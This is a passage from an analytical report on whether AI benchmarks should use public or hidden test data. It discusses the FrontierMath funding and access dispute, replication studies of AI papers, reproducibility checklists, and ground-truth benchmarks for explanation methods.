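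Epoch AI needed OpenAI's consent to name it as the funder. It asked before the November announcement but received consent only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper then thanked OpenAI for its "support"; the first four had not mentioned the company, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI still did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. According to the post, contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not even to email their problems, but many of them did not know about OpenAI's role.

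Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the funder's identity and the funder's access to the data. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later conceded that it could at least have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu also cited the holdout set as a safeguard, but another commenter quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that Epoch AI was still developing it.

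A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could test many experimental models on them and keep the changes that raised the score, an opportunity its competitors did not have. Closed items are supposed to prevent this kind of tuning.

There is a little evidence on whether access helped. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, had 48 unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of them and that its GPT-5 Pro model solved eight problems at least once over two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see, so the model solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI could read. This is reassuring, but eight problems are too few to rule out an advantage, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

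Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the scores. Glazer reported that Epoch AI's own test of OpenAI's o3-mini model gave 11%, while a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cited OpenAI's figure of 32%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. Glazer conceded that privacy made such results "less legible to the public".

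Epoch AI later found errors in many of the FrontierMath problems. In October 2025, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known, uncorrected errors at 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 338 that remain, 12 are public.

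Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models hardly changed. Comparisons between models had therefore been fairly sound, but the scores had understated what the models could do. The October analysis concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time, but some of those problems may have gone unsolved because they were faulty.

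Epoch AI has since built tests with public problems. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduces questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check proposed solutions and promises not to give any customer exclusive access. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. However, public problems become less useful as tests once they are solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that solved many of the 68 problems at once, and Epoch AI notes on its *FrontierMath Erdős* page that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models.

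### Which faults open items would have exposed

Publishing the problems would probably have exposed the errors sooner, because any mathematician could have checked an answer that looked wrong. But one of the public samples was misstated, and several models had been giving the correct answer to the problem as written. The public set is dated 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI did not correct the problem until January 2026. Publication did not lead to a quick correction here or for German Credit.

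Epoch AI found most of the errors by reviewing its own hidden problems with the help of AI, so that review did not depend on publication either. Curators of other closed tests could do the same at regular intervals and publish the error rate. Esposito and Zhang do not include an error rate in their list of disclosures, although their general call for openness about validity tests could cover one. The FrontierMath errors suggest that the list should include it explicitly, because disclosing the mathematicians' credentials would only have made the faulty problems look more reliable.

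Publishing the mathematics problems would not have revealed the funding, the contract or the unfinished holdout set, because the problems contain no information about them. A rule requiring disclosure of governance would have revealed all three at the announcement, which is good evidence for Esposito and Zhang's emphasis on procedures.

Publishing the problems would have ended OpenAI's privileged access by giving every company the same access, but every company could then also have trained on them. Third parties could have run their own tests to investigate the conflicting scores, but they still could not have used OpenAI's internal software. Publishing item-by-item results with problem numbers would have shown how much of the gap between the scores came from the choice of problems, without revealing any of them.

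### When authors choose their own data

The case for closed items depends on someone other than the developer holding them. Explanation research often has no such person. The team that proposes an attribution method usually also chooses the images, trains the classifier, picks the metric and reports the result. If this team keeps its test items closed, readers cannot check the result, while the people with the strongest reason to tune the method to those items can still see them. The case for closed items therefore does not justify these teams withholding their data.

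With an outside curator, closed testing can work better for explanation methods than for language models. M-GATE has to send its sentences to the companies whose models it tests, but an attribution method is usually a program that the curator can run on its own computers, as the EXACT prototype does, so the hidden images can stay there. Synthetic items are also easy to replace. A curator could publish the program that draws the tetromino images, keep the current batch hidden and release it after each round, although this protects little where the ground truth never varies. Medical scans on which doctors have marked the relevant region are more like FrontierMath problems, because they are expensive to replace and it takes another expert to notice a mistake.

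An independent curator may be hard to find in such a small field. For example, the tetromino benchmark shares an author with the attribution method later tested with its recipe. Because the recipe is public, a sceptical reader can repeat the comparison. If the test were hidden, the reader would have to trust that the people running it had not favoured their own method.

Authors without a curator could borrow part of PeerBench by registering a fingerprint of their image generator, classifier and metric settings before running an experiment. They could then no longer change the filler for removed pixels after seeing the results, a choice that reversed the ranking of methods in Wickstrøm and colleagues' experiment. They could still run everything in private first and register only the version that suited them. Taking the random seed from a public draw held after registration would make this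 harder, because they would not know the test images in advance. Wohnig and colleagues similarly use public randomness to decide which items auditors see. The authors would still choose the kind of image, and could choose one on which their method does well.

For assurance methods, a regulator or standards body could be the curator. It could test fairness tools on credit models with planted biases and keep the biases secret, so that vendors can't write tools that detect only those biases. The curator could publish how it builds the models, each tool's error rates and eventually the retired models. If a vendor helped to pay for the test or saw any of the models beforehand, the curator should disclose that when it publishes the first score.

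## Whether open data makes published results repeatable

Supporters of a public-data requirement expect it to let outsiders repeat published results. The best evidence on whether it does comes from attempts to repeat AI research in general, most of which is about models and learning algorithms. This evidence applies fairly well to tests of assurance and explainability methods, because those tests also consist of a dataset, some code and a score.

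### Thirty highly cited papers

The most direct evidence comes from a replication trial in which Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat the experiments in the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. The team excluded eight of the 30 papers at the start, including the one on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because repeating them would have required collecting new data or finding special hardware. That left seven papers with public code and data and 15 with public data only. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper, wrote any missing code themselves and did not contact the original authors.

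They counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment, and an experiment agreed with the original if it supported the same conclusion.

| Outcome | Code and data public | Only data public |
|---|---|---|
| Success: every finished experiment agreed | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success: some agreed | 1 | 4 |
| Failure: none agreed | 1 | 5 |
| No result: no experiment finished | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 15 |

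The team reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers that had both code and data (86%), compared with five of the 15 that had only data (33%).

The December 2024 preprint gives the first figure as six of seven in its text, but its paper-by-paper table shows only five. The difference is a paper on classifying hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The table marks this paper as a failure, although the same row shows that every experiment the team finished agreed with the original. In the version that Gundersen and colleagues published in April 2025, the table marks it as a success, which matches the text, so six of seven is the better figure.

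With so few papers, chance could still explain much of the gap. Fisher's exact test shows how much. The team reproduced 11 of the 22 papers overall. If sharing code made no difference, those 11 would be spread at random over the two groups, and the probability that six or more of the seven papers with code would be among them is

$$\frac{\binom{11}{6}\binom{11}{1}+\binom{11}{7}\binom{11}{0}}{\binom{22}{7}} \approx 0.032$$

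Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this probability to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Using the preprint's figure of five of seven would make it 0.17. The contrast is sharper for full successes alone (five of seven against one of 15), where the probability is about 0.004.

However, "success" is used loosely here. One paper counts as a success even though the team finished only one experiment out of ten, and another counts as a partial success because one experiment out of 68 agreed.

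Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the result. The percentages in the table imply that about 20 of 45 finished experiments agreed for papers with code, against 41 of 74 for papers without it. Two papers cause the reversal. One came with code, and none of its 24 finished experiments agreed. The other came with only data, and 34 of its 46 experiments agreed. Without these two papers, the counts are 20 of 21 and 7 of 28. The advantage of code is probably real, but including or excluding a single paper can change its measured size a lot.

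The time limit also favoured papers with code, because writing a method from scratch takes hours. Three of the five papers without a result lacked one only because time ran out. Code sharing was not assigned at random, so authors who release their code may also be more careful in other ways.

The trial's main limitation here is that every paper it compared had public data. It measures what code adds to open data but cannot show how much open data itself helps. The eight papers that dropped out suggest that closed data can stop a replication before it starts, but the team grouped missing data with missing hardware and did not try to repeat any of the eight.

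### Which data faults went with failure

The 11 papers that Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce would all have passed a rule that asked only for public data. The team recorded 20 kinds of problem, and faults in the data were among those most closely tied to failure. The team failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the article, or any of the four that did not describe the data split. It also failed with the one paper that used an unspecified subset, and with most of the four whose authors had not shared their preprocessed data.

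By contrast, the team reproduced all four papers with missing random seeds and every paper with poorly documented code. They concluded that documenting data matters more than documenting code, provided the code is public.

The conclusion about code is weaker than it looks. The team could notice a missing seed or a vague code comment only if they had code to read, and papers with code mostly succeeded despite such problems. To rank the problems, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts success or failure from the 20 kinds of problem. It classified 91% of the papers correctly, but it had almost as many inputs as papers, and they did not check it on other papers. It also gave missing seeds one of the largest weights, and that weight raised the predicted chance of success, although leaving out a seed cannot make a result easier to reproduce.

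The simple counts are more informative. If mismatched datasets were unrelated to failure, the chance that all five papers with them would be among the 11 that failed is about 1.8%. One such pattern could appear by chance among 20 kinds of problem, but this one has an obvious mechanism, since a different version of a dataset changes the items or labels used to compute the score. The undocumented splits are harder to interpret because a team with the original code can often find the split there, so missing code may explain some of those failures.

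A useful data condition would have to specify more than availability. It would need to require:

- the exact version of the dataset, with a fingerprint of the files so that a second team can confirm it has the same ones
- a list of the items in the training, validation and test sets, since "90/5/5" does not identify them
- any items that the authors left out
- the data in the form that the method received it, or the program that produces that form

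For a test of explanations, the condition should also cover the ground truth and the trained model.

### Other attempts to repeat AI research

Earlier replication rates vary widely, partly because researchers defined success differently. In a study published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. This is nearly twice the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues achieved with data alone. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in machine learning, Raff required at least 75% of a paper's claims to hold, which is stricter than the standard for partial success in the later trial.

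The higher rate probably reflects Raff's experience. He worked on the papers over several years and chose ones relevant to his own software library, so each new method resembled others he had already programmed. He also contacted authors, which raised the rate to 84%, according to Gundersen and colleagues. It is not clear which data he used. His result shows that a specialist can often reproduce results without the original code, but it doesn't compare open data with closed data either.

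In 2016, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting asked the easier question of whether published code from computer-systems research would run at all. Gundersen and colleagues give Collberg and Proebsting's success rate as 32%, while a later study by members of Gundersen's group gives it as 48.3%. The figures probably differ because they are based on different amounts of effort to get the code running. Neither figure measures whether the results were right.

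Even a complete release may not make results repeatable. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to repeat eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with only two (25%). Two out of eight and six out of seven are so far apart that neither is a good estimate for the whole field.

A larger and more recent comparison uses AI agents instead of human researchers. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they fixed one result in advance, a tolerance around it and a budget of computing time. A separate language model then graded the logs and outputs, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did as follows:

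| What the original authors released | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 14 of 34 |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 9 of 33 |
| Public data, but no code | 4 of 33 |

The pattern is the same as in the 30-paper trial. The difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the first two rows could be. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their budget, so lack of computing power was not the obstacle. More often, an agent without code wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers.

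Full releases also created problems. In 18 of the 136 runs on papers with a full release, the agent measured the wrong released artefact. For seven papers, a setting in the released model description or configuration file differed from the one in the paper. These problems are similar to the mismatched datasets in the older trial.

The absolute rates are less useful. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, ran each agent once per paper and had no human reproduction for comparison. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. The cause could be the agent, the hardware or the original paper. The agents may also have been trained on some of the released code. The benchmark has no group for closed data, because Salunkhe and colleagues treated data behind a paywall, sign-up form or permission request as unavailable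 and excluded papers that depended on it.

How well results can be repeated from data alone also depends on how standard the method is. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents received the data but not the code for social-science papers. The strongest reproduced more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly, after rounding. Whole tables and papers were harder to reproduce, and simple descriptive statistics were easier. A social scientist can often describe a regression in a few sentences, but an attribution method that involves sampling and a choice of background records and filler leaves readers much more to guess.

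Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, tested releases that contain more than the paper and its code. They first recovered the procedures and decisions that these leave out, such as the software environment, and saved them alongside the code. New agents then attempted 1,029 tasks from 36 papers, some with the original code and some with the enriched package. With the package, all four models succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Removing the code or the environment from the package reduced success the most. Humans had verified reference scores for every task, so the experiments were known to work, and the result is weak evidence about papers whose claims are wrong.

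A repeatable result can also be unimpressive. *A Code-Level Audit of X* cites a review of neural recommender systems in which the reviewers managed to reproduce 12 methods from prestigious conferences, but simple baselines beat 11 of them. Outsiders had to repeat the experiments to discover this, and allowing such discoveries is a better reason for openness than allowing others to match the original number.

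### The trend across 56,800 papers

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) studied how data and code sharing has changed in AI research. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to record, among other things, whether each of the 56,800 papers in the main programmes of five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 used an open dataset and linked to open code. When they checked 160 papers by hand, the model had classified about 94% correctly for open data and 93% for open code.

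Among the empirical papers, the use of open datasets rose from 68% to 91% and the use of open code from 13% to 69%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Coakley and colleagues estimated that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

Nobody repeated any experiments to obtain that estimate. It applies the two success rates from the 30-paper trial to the new counts:

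$$\hat{R} = 0.86\,b + 0.33\,d$$

Here $b$ is the share of papers with open code and open data, and $d$ is the share with open data only. The estimate is $0.86 \times 0.11 + 0.33 \times 0.57 \approx 0.28$ for 2014 and $0.86 \times 0.64 + 0.33 \times 0.27 \approx 0.64$ for 2024. Because the rates 0.86 and 0.33 are held constant, the estimate has to rise when sharing rises. It only expresses the amount of sharing as a reproducibility rate, so it is not evidence that sharing makes results reproducible.

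The formula also gives no credit to papers with private data. Coakley and colleagues describe the reproducibility of these papers as unknown but keep them in the total, which amounts to assuming that none can be reproduced. Without these papers, the estimate would rise from about 42% to 70%. The estimated contribution of open data comes entirely from this assumption. If code had accompanied open datasets only as often as in 2014, the growth of open data alone would have raised the estimate from 28% to about 38%. Most of the remaining increase comes from code sharing.

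The two constants are very uncertain, since one comes from seven papers and the other from 15. Coakley and colleagues give them 95% confidence intervals of roughly 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. The estimate for 2024 would be about 35% using both lower bounds and about 78% using both upper bounds. The constants also come from famous papers of 2012 to 2016, and may not fit the much larger output of 2024. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain".

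A link to code is also a weak sign that a paper's results can be traced. Coakley and colleagues did not open the links. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to inspect the code of 100 randomly chosen papers. The agent could retrieve code for 87 papers, but only eight had code it could find for every result it traced. It also reported 609 discrepancies, many of them differences between the method in the paper and the method in the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. The study did not measure how often the agent missed code that was there, so more than eight papers may have released complete code.

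Incomplete code is still useful. Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce seven papers that had public code. They could not finish four because some of the code was missing, but they reproduced three of those four at least in part.

### Whether checklists made a difference

Conferences have tried to improve sharing with reproducibility checklists, on which authors state whether they provide code, data and various experimental details. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, and three of the other four conferences followed. The fifth, ICLR, only invites authors to add a statement. Coakley and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after each checklist. The table gives the slopes in percentage points a year.

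| Conference | Start | Open datasets, before → after | Open code, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 2.77 → 1.60 | 5.04 → 4.91 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.66 → 1.11 | 4.47 → 4.42 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 3.61 → 0.53 | 4.80 → 5.20 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | −0.38 → −0.01 | 4.92 → 0.00 |
| ICML | 2023 | 1.35 → 1.62 | 5.67 → 1.42 |
| All five together | 2019 | 3.48 → 1.26 | 4.24 → 5.76 |

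The bottom row does not reliably show that checklists helped code sharing or that they harmed data sharing. Open data had less room to grow in the later period. If it rose by 3.48 percentage points a year from 68% in 2014, it reached about 82% in 2018, while closed data fell from 32% to 18%. By 2024 closed data was down to 9%. Its share shrank by about 13% a year in the earlier period and 11% a year in the later one, so the proportional decline barely slowed. Some of the remaining closed data is confidential and will stay closed under any checklist.

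The faster growth in open code is just as hard to attribute to the checklists. The bottom row splits all papers at 2019, when only NeurIPS had a checklist. When measured from the date each conference introduced its checklist, growth in open code sped up only at IJCAI.

Coakley and colleagues found faster growth after the checklist in 15 of 35 cases (seven kinds of information at each of five conferences), about what chance would give. Some of these cases are not a fair test because not every checklist covers all seven kinds. The conclusion still holds for the 26 cases that the checklists do cover, 12 of which show faster growth. The ICML figures are especially fragile because its trend line after the checklist is fitted to only two years of data.

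The one clear exception is hardware, which authors became much more likely to describe, above all at NeurIPS, where growth rose from 0.81 to 11.74 points a year. Documentation of splits, software and settings also grew faster at NeurIPS than before, but the release of data and code did not. An author can add the former details in a sentence, while releasing data or code takes more work and may need someone else's permission.

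Dataset splits are a worrying case because undocumented splits were associated with failed reproduction in the 30-paper trial. Growth in their documentation slowed from 2.19 to 0.41 points a year across all papers, and documentation trended downward at AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR and ICML after the checklists were introduced. Part of this decline may be measurement error, since the model often missed splits in papers that used no validation set.

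Authors also choose where to submit, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge. Those who dislike checklists may have moved to conferences without them. That would make sharing at the checklist conferences look better, so it cannot explain why the study found so little effect. Spillover might explain it, because authors often resubmit rejected papers to other conferences. Habits that NeurIPS encouraged in 2019 could have reached those conferences before they had checklists of their own.

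None of this shows that a mandate would fail, because a checklist lets authors answer "no" and still publish. The largest study of the subject, by Coakley and colleagues, also left out the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track, the forerunner of the track where organisers can now reject a paper for withholding its data. The study therefore doesn't cover the venues that can enforce a data requirement.

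### Replications of explainability and assurance papers

Few people have published replications of explainability papers, and none of the large studies reports a separate rate for them. The 30-paper trial included one paper on visualising what a neural network has learned, by Zeiler and Fergus. Its data was public but its code was not, and the team finished none of the paper's 20 experiments within 40 hours.

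Most of the other examples come from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, a small programme that invites people to repeat published work. For its 2022 round, it accepted 45 of 74 reports, most of them by students on machine-learning courses (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023, *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*). One report that received an honourable mention repeated a method for explaining graph neural networks. The challenge is now an official NeurIPS track, but it accepted only 16 papers on all subjects, while the main conference publishes thousands (ML Reproducibility Challenge, 2026).

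The clearest negative result concerns LICO, a method meant to improve both the accuracy of image classifiers and the quality of the heat maps that explain them. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* with common classifiers and two established explanation methods, Grad-CAM and RISE. They were "mostly unable to reproduce the authors' results" and found no consistent improvement in accuracy or interpretability.

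Explanation papers often make several kinds of claims, some of which are hard to test even with the original data. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that explains why a classifier chose one class over another. One claim is about how the classifier's output and accuracy change when the input changes, which anyone can measure. Another is that the heat map highlights "the most crucial areas for classification", which depends on what counts as crucial. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025) examines a system that recommends products and explains its recommendations. The original paper defined "explainability" as a set of scores. A second team can recompute such scores exactly without learning whether the explanations are good.

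When a replication fails, the reason may remain unknown. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, quotes a reviewer who could not tell whether a failed attempt reflected "a difference in the experimental setup" or programming errors. Shared data and saved outputs would narrow down the cause, because the second team could check each stage against the original instead of comparing only the final score.

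Access to data may be a bigger obstacle to repeating results in explainability than elsewhere in AI. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, found that many projects published their code but "far fewer" published their datasets. At the big conferences in 2024, by contrast, 91% of papers used open data and 69% linked to code. The survey gives no counts, but it covers fields such as medicine and finance, where confidential records are common. If the survey is right, evidence about adding code to open data is least relevant to these fields, where explanations matter most.

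Open data also does little to reduce the cost of tests that need people. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested whether explanations helped users understand an image classifier. The researchers set out to share their dataset, model, code, training videos and the study itself, but they estimated that repeating the work would still cost around £2,500, because a second team would have to recruit and pay new participants. A smaller version comparing one kind of explanation with the baseline would cost about £1,400.

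Independent replications of assurance methods seem even scarcer. The 2022 challenge was open to papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, but none of its five prize-winning reports covered a method for assessing whether an AI system is fit for use. Nobody yet knows how often a second team would get the same result from a published fairness or robustness test, with or without the original data.

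## Whether a shared dataset makes explanation and assurance methods comparable

Showing which of two methods is better takes more than repeatable scores. Researchers have to run both methods on the same test items and score them by a rule that fits what both are meant to do. A shared public dataset provides the test items. Choosing the scoring rule is harder, especially for explanations, because researchers disagree about what a correct explanation is.

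Attribution methods often contradict one another about the same output from the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Part of the reason is that they calculate different things:

- Gradient measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in each feature.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image, and divide the difference in output among the features.
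- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.
- KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling are two ways to estimate SHAP values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

### Real datasets without an answer key

Researchers use COMPAS, a dataset of US court records that includes defendants' race, age and sex, to predict who will reoffend, and Adult Income to predict who has a high income. Both datasets record the outcome for each person, so anyone can check a model's predictions, but they don't record why a particular model gave a particular person a high score. If SHAP attributes a defendant's score to earlier offences and LIME attributes it to age, the data can't show which explanation is correct.

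Afful (2025), in *ExplainBench*, offers a public toolkit for comparing explanations on these two datasets and on loan data from LendingClub. It covers SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which looks for small changes to a person's record that would have reversed the decision. The toolkit measures three properties:

- fidelity, or how closely the explanation reproduces the model's behaviour
- sparsity, or how few features the explanation involves
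- robustness, or how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly

Sparsity, robustness and fidelity are useful to measure. A rejected applicant has reason to distrust an explanation that changes completely when the stated income rises by a dollar. But a wrong explanation can do well on all three measures. One that blamed age in every case would be perfectly sparse and robust. High fidelity is harder for a wrong explanation to achieve, but when two features carry nearly the same information, a simple model can imitate the original using either. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments in which Riccardo Guidotti tested explanation methods on classifiers with known rules. Methods chosen for high fidelity still missed some of the features in the rules, particularly when there were many features.

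The metrics also mean different things for different kinds of explanation. A sparse SHAP explanation gives weight to few features, whereas a sparse DiCE explanation changes few features, and a feature can matter to a decision without being the easiest one to change. In the introduction, Afful promises a quantitative comparison of the methods, but the paper reports no scores. It therefore shows how such a comparison could work, but not which method does best.

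Researchers can come closer to knowing the correct explanation by planting a bias in real data. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) contains sets of photographs, for example of ambulances and vans, selected so that each class has its own bias. The release includes heat maps for one model and manual notes on what they highlight, and its files have a version number and a checksum. However, a bias in the photographs shows only what a model could have learned, and another model might ignore it. A new explanation method would also produce new heat maps that someone would have to annotate.

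### One explanation, two verdicts

Even complete knowledge of the data and the model doesn't settle which explanation is right. Take the earlier two-variable model, which recovers a signal $z$ from $x_1 = z + d$ and the disturbance $x_2 = d$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

Suppose that $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, so $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1.

One definition of importance is influence on the model, measured by setting each feature to zero in turn and recording how the output changes. Without $x_1$ the output falls from 1 to −3, so $x_1$ contributes 4. Without $x_2$ it rises from 1 to 4, so $x_2$ contributes −3. Under this definition, the correct explanation is $(4, -3)$, and $x_2$ is nearly as important as $x_1$.

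Under another definition, a feature is important only if it is associated with the target, meaning that its value alone carries some information about $z$. Since $x_2$ is pure disturbance, it carries none, and the correct explanation gives all the importance to $x_1$.

We can score two explanations by each definition. The influence score is the explanation's mean squared difference from $(4, -3)$. The association score is the share of its total importance, ignoring signs, that falls on $x_1$.

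| Explanation of $(x_1, x_2)$ | Error under influence (lower is better) | Share on $x_1$ under association (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $(4, -3)$ | 0 | 0.57 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 9 | 1 |

The explanations rank in opposite orders under the two definitions, even though the data, the model and the explanations are the same. More test items would not resolve this difference, because it comes from the scoring rule.

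Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, set out both definitions and argue for association. They accept that a suppressor variable such as $x_2$ can improve predictions, but say that it doesn't explain the relationship between the inputs and the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that, for linear models, several popular methods, including gradient-based ones, return the model's weights. Those methods therefore have to give importance to $x_2$, so they fail the association test by design.

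Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) hold in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that an explanation should describe what influenced the model's output, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

The association definition suits a doctor, who might otherwise mistake $x_2$ for a sign of disease. An engineer needs the definition that shows the model depends on $x_2$, because a broken sensor for $x_2$ would ruin the output. A benchmark can serve either reader, but its scores are useful only to people who know which definition it uses.

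Association also becomes harder to apply when features work together. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, call their one-feature-at-a-time version "tentative". In one of the tetromino problems, every image contains both a T and an L, each of which the program either adds to or subtracts from the background. The class depends on whether it treated both shapes the same way. No single pixel carries any information about the class, so the one-feature version would count every pixel as unimportant. The benchmark sensibly counts the pixels of both shapes, because together they determine the class. But by the same reasoning $x_2$ would count as important, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine $z$. Excluding $x_2$ depends on knowing how the data arose and that $x_2$ contains only disturbance. Researchers usually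 lack that knowledge about hospital records, though they have it for data they generate themselves.

### Benchmarks with built-in answers

Three recent benchmarks supply ground truth for explanations, but they don't define it in the same way.

| Benchmark | What counts as the correct explanation | What others can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | The pixels where a program drew the pattern that determines the class | Training and validation images and the classifiers, but not the test images or their ground truth |
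| XAI-Units | Usually the change in output when a feature moves to a baseline; for images and text, the region or word that should matter | Data generators, models and code |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | The change in output after removing part of an object or lowering a number by one step | Code and trained models |

EXACT, the platform that runs submitted methods on hidden images, uses the association definition. Clark and colleagues plan to include two image benchmarks besides the tetromino images. One uses brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, onto which a program draws three to five artificial lesions. The classifier must tell regular lesions from irregular ones, and the lesion pixels are the ground truth. The other uses tiny images in which a signal overlaps with a conspicuous but irrelevant pattern, so a method that highlights whatever stands out will lose points.

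The platform paper reports no new ranking but summarises earlier results on these benchmarks. Popular attribution methods often scored little or no better than random maps, and some did worse than an edge-detection filter that ignores the classifier. Explanations also varied between equally accurate types of classifier. On the brain scans, explanations improved with more extensive pre-training and with pre-training on similar images. An explanation method's score therefore depends partly on how the classifier was trained.

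The edge-detection result reflects badly on the attribution methods, but it doesn't prove that they misdescribed their classifiers. Clark and colleagues want classifiers that rely only on the class pattern, but they acknowledge that trained classifiers also use suppressor pixels. A method that correctly marks those pixels as important scores lower for doing so, even on importance mass accuracy.

### Unit tests for explanations

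*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this uncertainty by building models by hand instead of training them, so its designers know exactly what each network computes. Each test checks one kind of model behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one small function. The designers pair each network with synthetic data and release both.

One test covers conflicting features. For example, a normal temperature usually suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Another covers interactions, where one feature determines how much another counts. A third covers zeros that matter, such as a heart rate of zero. The table gives the error of five methods on hand-built models (lower is better).

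| Method | Conflicting features | Interactions | Meaningful zeros | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| LIME (plain linear version) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |

No method performs best in every case, and the reasons are often clear. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so a feature with a value of zero always gets zero importance. Gradient-based methods do poorly on conflicting features because the conflict pushes the gradients inside the network to zero. Such results are more useful than an overall ranking because a hospital can use them to avoid methods that do poorly on its kind of model. Lee and colleagues don't claim to provide a definitive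 ranking.

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same theoretical quantity, but their errors on conflicting features are 0.470 and 0.055, respectively. The gap probably comes from how the two programs approximate SHAP values. Each error measures the performance of a program with particular settings, so it is not enough to judge how well SHAP itself handles conflicts.

Lee and colleagues also found a fault in how Captum, a popular software library, implements DeepLIFT. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the classification and should receive no importance. DeepLIFT should have passed easily, but its average error was 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step for explanations of the network's raw scores, but Captum applied it to explanations of the final probabilities. When Lee and colleagues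 explained the raw scores and applied the step, the error fell to zero. Nobody could have found this fault by comparing explanations on COMPAS, because there would have been no correct answer to compare them with.

A known answer requires an artificial model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on ordinary trained networks, the error of Integrated Gradients on conflicting features fell from 0.175 to 0.060. This matched Shapley value sampling, which had been clearly more accurate on the hand-built model. They suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. But a trained network only approximates the intended rule, so its ground truth is also approximate.

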